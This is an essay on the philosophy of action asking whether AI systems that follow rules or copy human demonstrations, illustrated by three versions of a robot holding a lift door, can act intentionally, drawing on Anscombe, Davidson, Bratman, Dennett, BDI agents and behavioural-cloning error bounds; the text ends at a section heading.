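# Whether an AI That Copies What Others Do Can Act Intentionally

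## What it means to act intentionally

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, not something that merely happens in or to it. A person acts intentionally when flipping a switch to light a room, but not when sneezing or slipping on a wet floor. Philosophers have argued at length over what makes the difference, mostly with humans in mind, who deliberate, plan and can explain themselves. Some AI systems instead choose what to do by matching the situation to a rule or reproducing what people did in similar situations. Whether such behaviour can be intentional depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what "intentional" means.

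### A robot at a lift door

A delivery robot is standing in a lift. Someone carrying a stack of boxes hurries towards the lift, the doors begin to close, and the robot puts its arm across the gap. The doors stay open and the person gets in. Imagine three versions of this robot, with the same body and the same movement.

In version A, an engineer has written a rule to extend the arm if the camera detects a person with a load within three metres and the doors are closing. Both conditions are met, so the arm extends.

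In version B, engineers recorded people riding in lifts and trained the robot's control network to output whatever the person in the recording did in each situation. Nobody wrote a rule about lifts. The people in the recordings often held the door for someone with boxes, so the robot does too. The training did not measure whether anyone got in.

Version C has a model of how doors and people move, and it ranks a person inside the lift above a person left outside. It predicts that the doors will close in two seconds, that the person needs four, and that an arm in the gap would keep the doors open. It extends its arm because that movement has the best predicted outcome.

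Version C looks most like a person holding a door on purpose, version A looks least like one, and version B is hard to classify.

### Aboutness, blame and consciousness

Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a different sense, to mean the property of being about something. A belief that the doors are closing is about the doors. A printed notice that the doors are closing is also about the doors, but a notice doesn't act intentionally. All three robots have internal signals that track the person with the boxes. If one robot's signals are about the person, so are the others', so we can't use aboutness to determine which robot holds the door intentionally.

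Moral responsibility is also different from intentional action. People can deserve blame for things they did unintentionally. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a drunk driver who accidentally injures someone. And a two-year-old can throw a spoon on purpose without being answerable for it in the way an adult would be. The same might be true of a robot that holds a door intentionally.

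*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The definition does not mention felt experience. Anyone who thinks that only conscious beings have beliefs will reject this separation of intentional agency from consciousness, but that view of belief needs its own argument. For List, free will also requires alternatives to choose from and control of the action by the agent's own beliefs and desires.

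List argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that being a machine does not rule out agency. A person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, so if mindless parts ruled out agency, they would rule it out in people too. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) suggests that AI systems lack genuine agency, because philosophers commonly explain action by the agent's mental states and AI systems are not known to have such states in the traditional sense. The step from not knowing that they have these states to concluding that they lack agency seems weak. The argument also treats all AI systems alike, although versions A and C differ in the respect that matters. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses a less demanding standard, counting systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals.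 On that view agency comes in degrees, but it remains unclear how a system must behave to meet this standard.

### Reasons and descriptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of intention. Someone may intend to visit the zoo next week, buy a map with the intention of going there, and walk through the gate intentionally. Theories differ over which of these explains the others.

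In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer, if there is one, gives a reason for acting. Many answers that begin with "because" give no such reason. In a passage available in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, someone who has knocked a cup off a table explains that a face seemed to appear at the window and made them jump. This explanation gives a cause of the movement but not a reason for it. An answer that mentions something in the past can still give a reason, as "He killed my father" does in reply to "Why did you kill him?"

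An agent can also reject the question "Why are you doing that?" by saying "I was not aware I was doing that", or by giving an answer which shows that they learned of the action only by watching it happen. The second kind of answer rejects the question because, on Anscombe's view, people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, which she calls practical knowledge. An agent who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question but has no reason to give. Someone doodling in a meeting might answer this way and still be doodling intentionally.

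The same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In Anscombe's example, a man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. If asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he would say he didn't know he was. Likewise, a passenger holding a lift door may be scratching the paint with a ring without knowing it. So we need to ask whether the robot intentionally *holds the door for the person* or intentionally does something else that the same movement amounts to, because asking only whether it acts intentionally is too loose.

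Philosophers disagree about whether people intentionally cause the side effects they know their actions will have. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water he knows is poisoned into a house and protests that he was only doing his job. For Anscombe, that reply is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional, so he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the poisoning as intentional. If version C forecasts that holding the door will delay someone on the sixth floor, the same dispute arises about whether it delays that person intentionally.

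Descriptions of this kind come in an order, which repeated "Why?" questions bring out. The passenger is stretching out an arm to block the gap, blocking the gap to keep the doors open, and keeping the doors open so that the person can get in. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, points out that these questions run from the means to the end, while an agent reasons from the end back to the means. Version C computes in the same order as the agent, from a person inside the lift to open doors to an arm in the gap, and "so that the person can get in" looks like a true answer about it. Anscombe adds a condition that makes this more than a manner of speaking. Someone who does one thing in order to bring about another must treat "but that won't bring it about" as incompatible with having that intention. If version C receives the information that the lift is out of service, its forecast changes and the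 arm comes down. Version A's arm stays out, because its rule contains nothing about anyone getting in. What version B does depends on whether the recordings include broken lifts.

The best available answer for version A is "because the rule says to". This resembles "I put it down because he told me to", a case where Anscombe thought the line between a mental cause and a reason was not sharp. For version B, one might answer "because that's what people do". This can be a good reason for a person who respects custom, but for version B it may only describe how the engineers trained it.

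An Anscombean need not examine the robot's internal workings to apply this account. Anscombe argued that calling an action intentional does not refer to some extra feature that accompanies it. Likewise, writing out someone's practical reasoning in full describes an order among the things done, whatever went on psychologically. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social" for this reason. The account cannot require speech either, since Anscombe also discusses intention in animals. But there must be enough of a pattern for the question "Why?" to apply. If "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such question and no intentional action. A machine with a single isolated trick shows very little of the pattern needed.

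### The right kind of cause

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that an account based on patterns left something out. A passenger may know that stretching out an arm would keep the doors open, and be glad to let the boxes in, yet stretch out an arm only to look at a watch. The passenger has a reason to make the movement but does not make it for that reason. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection whose opening essay dates from 1963, takes the missing element to be causation. The agent must have a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believe that this action is of that kind, and the attitude and belief must together cause the action. Pro attitudes include desires and passing fancies, and also moral views and social conventions, so far as the agent has adopted them as attitudes.

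Davidson holds that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. This is one action with four descriptions. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

Version C fits this account best. Its forecast serves as the belief and its ranking as the pro attitude, though a sceptic should question whether a stored ranking can count as an attitude at all. Version A lacks one of the two parts. Its rule has a condition about the situation (a person carrying a load, closing doors), but nothing in it represents the *action* as having some feature that counts in its favour. Version B's network might or might not contain such a pair of states. Its training rewarded matching the recordings, which it could do with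 or without them.

Finding the two states is not enough, because they can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson's example is a climber who holds another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They have caused exactly the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson argues that it doesn't help to require that the want and belief first produce a further want, to loosen the grip, because the same question then comes up twice, about how the further want arose and about how it led to the loosening. The cause has to follow "the right sort of route", and he despaired of spelling out what that is.

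Version C's forecasting might draw so much power that the brake on the arm fails and the arm drops into the gap, letting the person get in. The forecast and the ranking would have caused the doors to stay open, but the robot would not have held them open on purpose, just as the climber did not let go on purpose. With version B, there are beliefs and desires behind the arm's movement, because the people in the recordings held doors for reasons. Those reasons caused their behaviour, the recordings of it shaped the network, and the network moves the arm. The reasons therefore help cause the door to be held, but they belong to other people, and Davidson left no rule for judging such a case.

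### Plans

Someone can intend to build a squirrel house without ever starting to build it. Davidson's early theory had trouble explaining such intentions because there is no action for the belief and desire to cause, and he later came to treat intending as an attitude in its own right. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from these intentions about the future. People settle in advance what they will do, and these plans coordinate their activities over time and with other people's. Intentions therefore have to be consistent with one another in a way that desires do not. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even if he knows there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational because they could not both be part of one workable plan.

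Plans also reduce the amount of deliberation an agent needs. Bratman and two AI researchers used this idea to design an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988). Deliberation takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting can stop weighing alternatives. It works out how to get there, ignores options that conflict with getting there, and assumes it will attend when planning the rest of the day. In the design, a filter discards options that are incompatible with existing plans before the agent deliberates, and an override lets some of them be reconsidered. If the override is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders so often that its plans save no deliberation, but if it is not sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that ought to matter.

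This account distinguishes two builds of version C. The first adopts a plan to get the person aboard. It then considers only how to do it, such as with its arm or the door-open button. It rejects a call from the fourth floor because answering it would conflict with the plan, and gives up the plan if the fire alarm sounds. The second build makes a new forecast ten times a second and chooses whichever movement scores best at that instant. Both might satisfy Davidson, but only the first has a plan that commits it to a course of action. Version A, as described, has no plan. Version B's training didn't require one, although a network that copies people carrying out their plans may behave as if it has one.

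An action can be intentional without itself being planned. Bratman argues for this with a pair of video games. A skilled, ambidextrous player aims at one target with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. The player hits target 1, and surely does so intentionally. But if the player intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit target 2. Intending both would be irrational, yet the player's strategy is sensible. So the player hit target 1 intentionally while intending something slightly different, perhaps only to try for each target. Bratman concludes that acting intentionally generally requires intending something, but not necessarily the action performed.

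Even that requirement may be too strong. In a footnote, Bratman considers someone who reaches up and catches a ball that comes without warning. The catch, unlike a blink at the ball, seems intentional, but it is hard to find any intention behind it, and Bratman leaves the question open. Version B's arm shoots out in much the same way, quickly, appropriately and without a plan. If the catch can be intentional, the absence of a plan cannot by itself rule version B out, and one has to explain what distinguishes the catch from the blink.

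### How a machine comes by its behaviour

A few terms from machine learning make it possible to put the question about copying more exactly.

A system's policy is the mapping it follows from situations to outputs. It includes what the system would do in situations that never come up. A written rule, a trained network and a forecasting program can all have the same policy.

Behavioural cloning means training a policy to give the same output as a demonstrator in each recorded situation. The training compares the policy's outputs with the recording, without measuring the effects of those outputs. Version B was trained this way, so it is an imitator, meaning a system that learned its policy by reproducing what others did.

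Reinforcement learning trains a policy with rewards that depend on the effects of its outputs. A robot trained this way would try various movements at the lift, receive a reward whenever the person got in, and become more likely to repeat the movements that had led to this. Although results shaped the finished policy, it need not contain any forecast of them and may be as reflex-like as version A's rule.

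A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. This training is close to behavioural cloning, with the writers of the text as the demonstrators. Further training turns the base model into an assistant and often includes reinforcement learning, so the assistants people use are not purely imitators.

In these terms, whether the robot holds the door intentionally may depend on any of three things. The first is its behaviour, meaning its whole policy and not just what it does in the lift scene. Engineers could in principle extend version A's list of rules and version B's recordings until both matched version C in every situation, including when a lift is broken. If only behaviour matters, all three robots would then hold the door intentionally or none would. The second is the process that produces the behaviour, which Davidson and Bratman would examine. The third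 is how the system acquired that process, whether from results, from a designer or from other people's example.

How a robot was produced does not determine the process that moves its arm. Suppose researchers examine a version B network and find that, in learning to match the recordings, it has come to forecast what the doors will do and to rank outcomes, and that these together drive the arm, as in version C. Anyone who still denies that it holds the door intentionally has to explain why a history of copying should disqualify a process that would otherwise count as intentional. Now suppose engineers run version C in advance on every situation it could meet, store the outputs in a table, and ship a robot that only looks them up. Anyone who thinks this robot holds the door intentionally has to explain why it does not matter that, when the arm goes out, nothing inside the machine is working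 out whether the person will get in.

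## Rules that fire when a situation is recognised

Version A of the delivery robot, the one with a written rule, is a kind of AI program called a production system. The mathematician Emil Post proposed production systems in 1943 as a general model of computation. AI researchers later used them to simulate human problem-solving and to build programs that did the work of experts. In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King describe three components: a set of rules, a database of symbols that record the current situation, and an interpreter that applies the rules to the database.

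### Matching, choosing and acting

In *Rules in Production Systems*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) call a production system's data base "working memory" because its contents keep changing. Every rule has the form IF conditions THEN actions, where the conditions test working memory and the actions alter it. The interpreter finds every rule whose conditions hold in working memory, selects which of these to fire, carries out their actions, and then repeats the cycle on the altered memory.

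The middle step, conflict resolution, selects which rule to fire when several match at once. The interpreter might take the first rule in the list, the rule with the most conditions, or the one that matches the newest fact. It might also skip a rule that has already fired on the same facts, which keeps it from repeating itself forever.

Suppose version A has three rules, and its interpreter prefers the rule with more conditions.

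- CLEAR: IF the doors are closing, THEN keep the arm folded.
- HOLD: IF the doors are closing AND a person with a load is outside within three metres, THEN extend the arm.
- FOLD: IF the arm is extended AND no person with a load is outside within three metres, THEN fold the arm.

The robot's sensors update working memory between cycles. Leaving out the cycles in which nothing fires, the scene at the lift goes like this.

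| Cycle | Working memory | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doors closing, arm folded, person with boxes 4 m away | CLEAR | The arm stays folded |
| 2 | Doors closing, arm folded, person with boxes 2.5 m away | CLEAR and HOLD | HOLD wins, with two conditions against one, and the arm extends |
| 3 | Doors open, arm extended, nobody with a load outside | FOLD | The arm folds |

FOLD has a negative condition, which in Brachman and Levesque's scheme holds whenever working memory contains no matching fact. FOLD therefore fires whether the person steps into the lift or gives up and takes the stairs. None of the three rules depends on which happened.

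Version A is still quite responsive. Davis and King point out that a production system re-examines its whole database on every cycle, whereas an ordinary program mostly follows the steps of whichever procedure is running. A production system can therefore react within one cycle to any change in the facts it stores, but version A reacts only to changes that its rules cover.

Suppose someone has propped the lift open with a crate. The door motor keeps pushing, and version A reads the motor's signal as "doors closing", so HOLD fires. The arm goes out across a gap that would have stayed open anyway, and probably gets in the way of the person with the boxes.

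An engineer could keep the arm folded in this case by adding a condition to HOLD that there is no crate in the doorway. But extending the arm is equally pointless if another robot is already holding the doors or the lift is out of service, and each case needs its own condition because HOLD doesn't represent what the arm is for. Version C, which forecasts outcomes, needs no such list as long as its model covers crates. With a crate in the doorway, it predicts that the person will get in with or without the arm, so extending the arm gains nothing.

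Rules can also produce an orderly result that none of them represents. Brachman and Levesque describe a system with two rules for arranging bricks. One picks up the largest brick in a heap if the hand is empty, and the other puts the brick in hand at the next place in a row and advances a counter. Given bricks of sizes 10, 30 and 20, the system arranges them from largest to smallest in six steps. It seems to be trying to make an ordered row. But if someone then knocked the largest brick back onto the heap, the system would put it in fourth place, behind the two smaller ones, whereas a person sorting bricks would put it back at the front.

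### Rules that serve a goal

A rule-based system can still have goals, since its working memory can hold a goal in the same way as any other fact. One of Brachman and Levesque's sample entries is a goal to open a door, with an importance of 5. Another example models how people subtract. When the goal is to get the units digit and the digit to be taken away is too large, a rule replaces that goal with the goal of borrowing from the tens.

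The psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon suspected that human thought is organised this way. According to Davis and King, Newell and Simon argued that production systems model human problem-solving so well because a production system generates it. Newell and Simon admitted that they had no conclusive case, and Davis and King left the question open. But if the suspicion is even roughly right, people's most deliberate actions come from rules firing, so version A can't be disqualified just for running on rules. A better objection is that its rules contain no goal.

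Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures supply one. They grew out of Bratman's account of planning, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes three meanings of the name: a philosophical view of people as planning agents, a logic of belief and intention, and a family of programming frameworks. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) set out the basic program, which stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately. On each cycle it reads a queue of events, generates options, selects some and adds them to its intentions. It then carries out a step if one is due, and takes in new events. Finally, it drops desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible. Version A has no equivalent of this last step because it has no stored goal to compare with the outcome.

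Rao and Georgeff describe a trial of such a system at Sydney airport, where it sequenced arriving aircraft. One agent worked out the best landing order and kept to it until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed in that order or that the next one could not meet its assigned time. A change in the wind did not by itself make it recalculate. They call this kind of agent single-minded. A blindly committed agent would reject any new belief that conflicted with its commitment, while an open-minded one would also drop its commitment if its desires changed. A blindly committed robot at a broken lift might keep holding out its arm exactly as version A does, even though the robot has a goal.

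The architecture does not guarantee a goal behind every movement, either. BDI programmers often write plans that an event sets off directly, such as a plan to make tea that starts when the agent is thirsty. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, object that the result such a plan is meant to achieve remains "in the mind of the designer". As with HOLD, the running program has no record of that result.

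To fix this, they attach every plan to an explicit goal, usually with a test of whether the goal is already met according to the agent's beliefs. The agent can still react to events, but only within a plan for some goal. The interpreter runs the test before adopting a plan, and on each cycle it drops plans whose goals have been reached.

Suppose an engineer rebuilds version A in this way. The main goal is that the person is aboard, the subgoal is that something is blocking the doorway, and the plan for the subgoal is to extend the arm. If the robot believes that a crate or another robot's arm is already blocking the doorway, it treats the subgoal as met and never adopts the plan. Once it believes the person is aboard, it drops the main goal and any remaining plans under it. Checking whether the robot believes a goal is already met replaces a growing list of exceptions.

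The engineer still chose the goal, wrote the plan and had to make sure the robot's beliefs would register a crate as blocking the doorway. The rebuilt robot does not forecast anything, but its arm movement now depends on whether a stored goal has been met, so "to block the doorway" describes something in the robot as well as in the engineer's head.

Describing these systems as having "intentions" shows much less. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) defines an intention as a plan the robot adopts when an event matches the plan's trigger and the robot's beliefs satisfy its conditions. Someone could rewrite HOLD as such a plan, and version A would then have an "intention" to extend its arm without behaving any differently. The usage has carried over to newer systems, and *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) identifies the intentions of an agent built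 on a generative model with its active plans and tool calls. Engineers can define the term this way, but the definition can't establish that a system does anything on purpose.

### Conforming to a rule and obeying one

Version A has a rule that makes its arm move, but the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a reason to doubt that it obeys the rule. In *Language, Rules and Behavior*, he distinguished action that merely conforms to a rule from action that occurs because of it. If he trains an animal to sit up when he snaps his fingers, its behaviour conforms to the generalisation that it sits up at that sound, but the animal does not act *on* a rule of doing so.

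Sellars later added a category in between, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (Akagi, 2009) quotes a definition on which such behaviour shows a pattern because the tendency to produce it has been reinforced and the tendency to depart from it extinguished. Those who produce the behaviour don't have to intend the pattern. Sellars needed this category to explain how anyone learns a language. If speaking meant obeying the rules of the language, a child would have to understand those rules first, which already takes a language. Children must therefore be trained in patterns before they can obey rules.

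Akagi uses examples to show where the category begins and ends. A falling body accelerates at a constant rate, but nothing selected it for doing so, and it merely conforms to a law. Bees perform the dances that direct other bees to food because natural selection favoured dances that worked. A well-maintained clock chimes at the right time because its designer, maker and keeper have all seen to it. The clock is therefore subject to what Sellars called a rule of criticism, a rule about how something ought to be. One such rule is that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour. A rule of action applies to agents who can do something because the rule requires it.

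Version A is a difficult case for this scheme because, unlike the animal or the clock, it has an explicit rule written inside it. Sellars held that a rule functions as a rule only if it is in some sense internal to the action, and HOLD seems to meet that condition. But he also thought that words like "correct" and "proper" distinguish a rule from a mere generalisation. An agent that grasps a rule can recognise that some conduct would be a mistake. Version A's interpreter executes HOLD but doesn't treat it as a standard, since if the arm jams, nothing in the robot registers that it has failed to do what HOLD requires.

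So version A belongs with the clock. People can say its arm *ought* to come out when someone with boxes approaches, but only the engineer can act on this criticism of the robot. Version B, trained on recordings, fits the middle category more literally because its training strengthened some tendencies and weakened others.

Obeying a rule requires grasping it, but obeying rules is only one way of acting intentionally. A person who reaches for a glass of water does so on purpose without obeying any rule about glasses. Similarly, a robot could fail Sellars's test and still hold the door intentionally, if the movement served one of the robot's purposes.

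### Responses and purposes

*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) starts from a common philosophical distinction between responses and purposive actions. Responses include reflexes and learned reactions to a stimulus, and associations can explain them. Purposive actions normally happen only when they serve the agent's purpose, so explaining one means showing why it made sense given that purpose. On a standard account that Butterfill cites, to act purposively the agent must have a goal that could lead to any of several actions and normally leads to the most appropriate one.

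A purely reactive rule system like version A responds rather than acts intentionally. It has no stored goal and only one movement, which it makes whether or not that would help. The rebuilt BDI version comes closer to acting intentionally, especially if the engineer gives it a second plan for keeping the doorway clear, such as pressing the door-open button. It can then press the button when a trolley is in the way of its arm, so which of its few actions it takes depends on its goal.

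Butterfill claims that there are two kinds of purposive action. Suppose people see the last bus about to leave and start running. They may have no idea whether they are running to reach it before it goes or to get the driver to notice them and wait. They are running for a purpose, and there may be a particular reason why they run, but they are not acting out of an awareness of that reason. Butterfill calls such actions information-based but unreflective, and includes the actions of infants, dogs and rats among them. The other kind is action done for reasons, in which the agent's awareness of the reasons *as* reasons helps to bring the action about.

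The BDI robot could belong only to the unreflective kind. It has a goal and picks a suitable means, but it never considers whether the goal justifies the means. People running for a bus don't reflect on their reasons either, which weakens the common objection to machine agency that robots don't reflect on theirs.

As Butterfill notes, the philosopher Ruth Millikan explains both responses and purposes by their functions, which depend on what earlier instances of the behaviour achieved, and implies that no sharp boundary separates them. If this approach extends to machines, and the engineers kept HOLD because it got people aboard, then getting people aboard would be its function, and version A would differ from the BDI robot only in degree. But the clock's chime would likewise have the function of telling people the time, and it would be odd to say that the clock chimes on purpose. Having a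 function may be part of what makes an action intentional, but it does not seem to be enough.

### Treating the robot as an agent

Daniel Dennett instead asked how people predict what a system will do. In what he called the physical stance, they use physics, for example to work out how far a strip made of two metals will bend as it warms. In the design stance, they recognise the strip as part of a thermostat and predict that the heating will come on when the room gets cold, because thermostats are made to do that. In the intentional stance, they treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those wants.

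Dennett claimed that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and richly enough, and that there is no further fact inside the system about whether it really has them. On this view, people should judge version A by what it does across the whole range of situations, and examining its internals could at most help them predict its behaviour.

Someone can correctly predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but the design stance gives the same prediction more simply. If an engineer improves the thermostat until it can also close windows, order fuel and light a fire when the boiler fails, predicting its behaviour from its design becomes laborious, while "it wants the room to be warm" covers more and more cases. This happens even though the engineer never installed a separate part called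 a desire. Dennett concluded that there is no single point at which a mere mechanism becomes a believer, and that the simple thermostat sits at the bottom of a continuous scale.

Taking the intentional stance does not necessarily mean crediting version A with intentions. Anyone who assumes that version A wants the person aboard will predict its arm movement correctly in the ordinary scene, but will be wrong about the crate and the broken lift. Its three rules predict its behaviour better. The BDI robot does what the stance predicts when there is a crate. But if an engineer added enough rules to version A to make it match version C in every situation, the stance would apply equally to both robots, however differently they worked inside.

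### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block thought this consequence was wrong and imagined a machine to show why. A judge holds a typed conversation of limited length, such as an hour, and tries to tell whether the other party is a person. Programmers write down every conversation of that length in which the second party's replies are sensible, and the machine stores them all. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It repeats this until the hour is up.

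The machine would converse as well as the programmers could. But it only searches a list, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, only what the programmers put into the list. If he is right, two systems can behave identically although one thinks and the other doesn't, so to tell whether a system thinks we need to know how it produces its behaviour as well as what the behaviour is.

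One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge can choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a 30-turn conversation can go 1,000^30, or 10^90, different ways, which is more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that can keep up a long conversation must therefore use a more compact method to work out its replies, and perhaps using such a method is what thinking is.

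Block could grant all of this, because his point about what intelligence is requires only that the machine be conceivable. The reply about size shows that good conversation is excellent evidence of thinking, but not that thinking consists of good conversation, which is the claim he was attacking. Dennett went further and denied that anything could behave in every way like a thinking person while having no thoughts. On this view, people feel that the machine must have no thoughts because they picture a small list and forget what the real one would have to contain.

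That defence is much weaker for the robot that looks up version C's movements in a stored table. Suppose both robots take in only ten yes-or-no readings, such as whether the doors are closing and whether someone outside is carrying a load, and choose their movements from the current readings alone. There are only 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, so the table would fit on a single cheap chip and the lookup robot would be easy to build.

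A follower of Dennett can answer that the behaviour of a robot with ten readings is too simple for the intentional stance to be worth using, so neither robot has intentions. But the original version C still forecasts whether the person will get in and moves its arm because of the forecast, and it seems strange to disregard this just because its sensors are poor. The alternative is to say that both robots hold the door intentionally, even though the table contains no goal and no forecast. Block's point looks stronger here than in conversation. When a small table can reproduce the behaviour, it makes sense to look at the process behind it.

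### Reasons why and reasons for which

*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) draws a distinction that helps clarify what to look for inside an AI. If a student misses a lecture because of oversleeping, the oversleeping is a reason *why* the student missed it, but not a reason *for which* the student did so. If the student keeps oversleeping and sees a doctor about it, the oversleeping is now a reason for which the student acts.

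There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does. Sandis divides them into structuring causes, which come from how people programmed the robot, and triggering causes, which come from its surroundings. For version A, the structuring cause is HOLD and the triggering cause is the approach of a person with boxes while the doors are closing. Sandis asks whether robots can also act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do. Sandis thinks this matters because people may hand significant decisions over to machines and would want the machines to make them for reasons.

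Being able to cite its rules does not show that a system acts intentionally. Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program with about 500 rules, to help doctors treat bacterial infections. It could explain its conclusions largely because its knowledge was stored as separate rules that it could display. A doctor reading one of these rules might find a good reason to suspect a particular organism, but in MYCIN the rule was part of what caused the output. Version A could likewise display HOLD when someone asked about its arm. This would explain why the arm moved, but it would not show that the robot saw anything as a reason to move it.

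Storing the relevant fact isn't enough either. Butterfill imagines that Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him. He believes that she is very wealthy and that favouritism doesn't impress wealthy people. Yet his belief that she is wealthy, together with his desire for her good opinion, causes him to favour her. Her wealth is not his reason for doing so, because he believes it makes favouritism less likely to impress her. Similarly, Version A's record that a person is carrying boxes causes the arm to move, but the robot doesn't use the record to assess whether moving the arm is a good idea.

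The BDI robot comes closer. Bordini and colleagues write that an agent with their kind of plan "knows" for which goal it is executing its reactive rules. More exactly, the agent has a stored link between the reaction and the goal. This link affects what the robot does, because it considers extending its arm only as a way of blocking the doorway and doesn't extend it if something already blocks the doorway. On a view of agency like List's, which does not require felt experience, that may be enough for the blocked doorway to count as the robot's own reason. Someone who thinks that nothing can matter to a machine without feelings will say that the reason ultimately belongs to the engineer, who wanted people to be able to catch the lift.

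## Copying learned from examples

Version B of the delivery robot learned from recordings of people in lifts, and no engineer gave it a written rule or a goal. It learned by behavioural cloning, which treats a recording as a list of pairs, each containing a situation and what the person did in it. For example, the person put an arm out when the doors were closing and someone with boxes was outside, but stood still when the doors were closing and nobody was there. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, points out that the method needs only the demonstrations, without a reward or any knowledge of how the environment works.

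### Pairs of situation and act

A policy π gives each possible act *a* in a situation *s* a probability, written π(a|s). Training adjusts the network to make this sum, taken over every recorded pair, as large as possible:

Σ log π(a|s)

The sum grows as the policy gives more probability to what people did. Suppose ten recordings show the same situation and the person held the door in eight of them. If the robot holds the door with probability *p*, those recordings contribute 8 log *p* + 2 log(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.8. So in that situation the trained robot holds the door about eight times in ten, and fails to hold it about as often as people did.

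The sum does not depend on what happened next, so the best value of *p* would still be 0.8 even if the lift had left without the person in all eight of those recordings.

Real situations almost never repeat exactly, so the network also has to respond sensibly to cases between and beyond the recorded ones. The pairs don't determine how it does this. It could fit the recordings by responding to boxes, to the direction people face, or to a forecast of who will reach the lift.

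Language models learn in the same way. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning (a token is a word or a piece of one). The situation is the text so far and the act is the next token. For a text with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, following a prompt *x*, training maximises the sum of

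log π(aₕ | x, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁)

over every position *h* in every text. The only effect an act has in this setting is to lengthen the text, which becomes the next situation. During training, though, the text so far always comes from the human writer, whatever the model would have put there. Once people use the model to write, it has to continue from its own words.

### Small errors that grow

That change matters because a copier's mistakes can put it in situations its demonstrators never faced. A self-driving car trained on competent drivers has seen very few examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. If it drifts there, it has little to copy, and its next movement may well make things worse.

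Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it in this form:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the total loss over a task of T steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The demonstrator's policy is π*, and ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations the demonstrator meets. An error can happen at any of the T steps and can add loss at up to T steps, which is why T is squared.

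With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the expected extra loss would be 0.1 if each error affected only the step on which it happened, but the bound is 10. For 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and 40.

This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which each output depends on the one before, so a wrong output can carry over to the next. With the same error rate and 100 outputs, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes on average instead of 0.1.

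Their remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator act and records the situations it reaches. An expert then labels each one with the right act, and the engineers retrain the imitator on the enlarged set. If the expert could recover from any of the imitator's mistakes within a few steps, the extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T².

A car that steers back onto the road after drifting may still be a pure copier, because DAgger teaches this correction with more examples of the same kind. The original car's failure to steer back may suggest that it copied the drivers' movements without their aim. Drivers steer back because they want to stay on the road, and a car with that aim would have done the same even though the recordings contained few examples of steering back from the verge.

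Compounding error results mainly from imperfect copying, so it doesn't show that a system lacks an aim either. Rohatgi and colleagues restate an earlier result for the case where some setting of the network matches the demonstrator exactly. With enough recordings, the imitator's output then comes close in quality to the demonstrator's, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as the sequences get longer. But sometimes no setting matches. For example, a robot that reacts only to the current camera image can't fully copy a person who remembers hearing that the lift is out of service. Rohatgi and colleagues show that ordinary next-token training can then choose a model whose error grows with length, even though a much better setting of the same network was available.

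### Braking because the brake light is on

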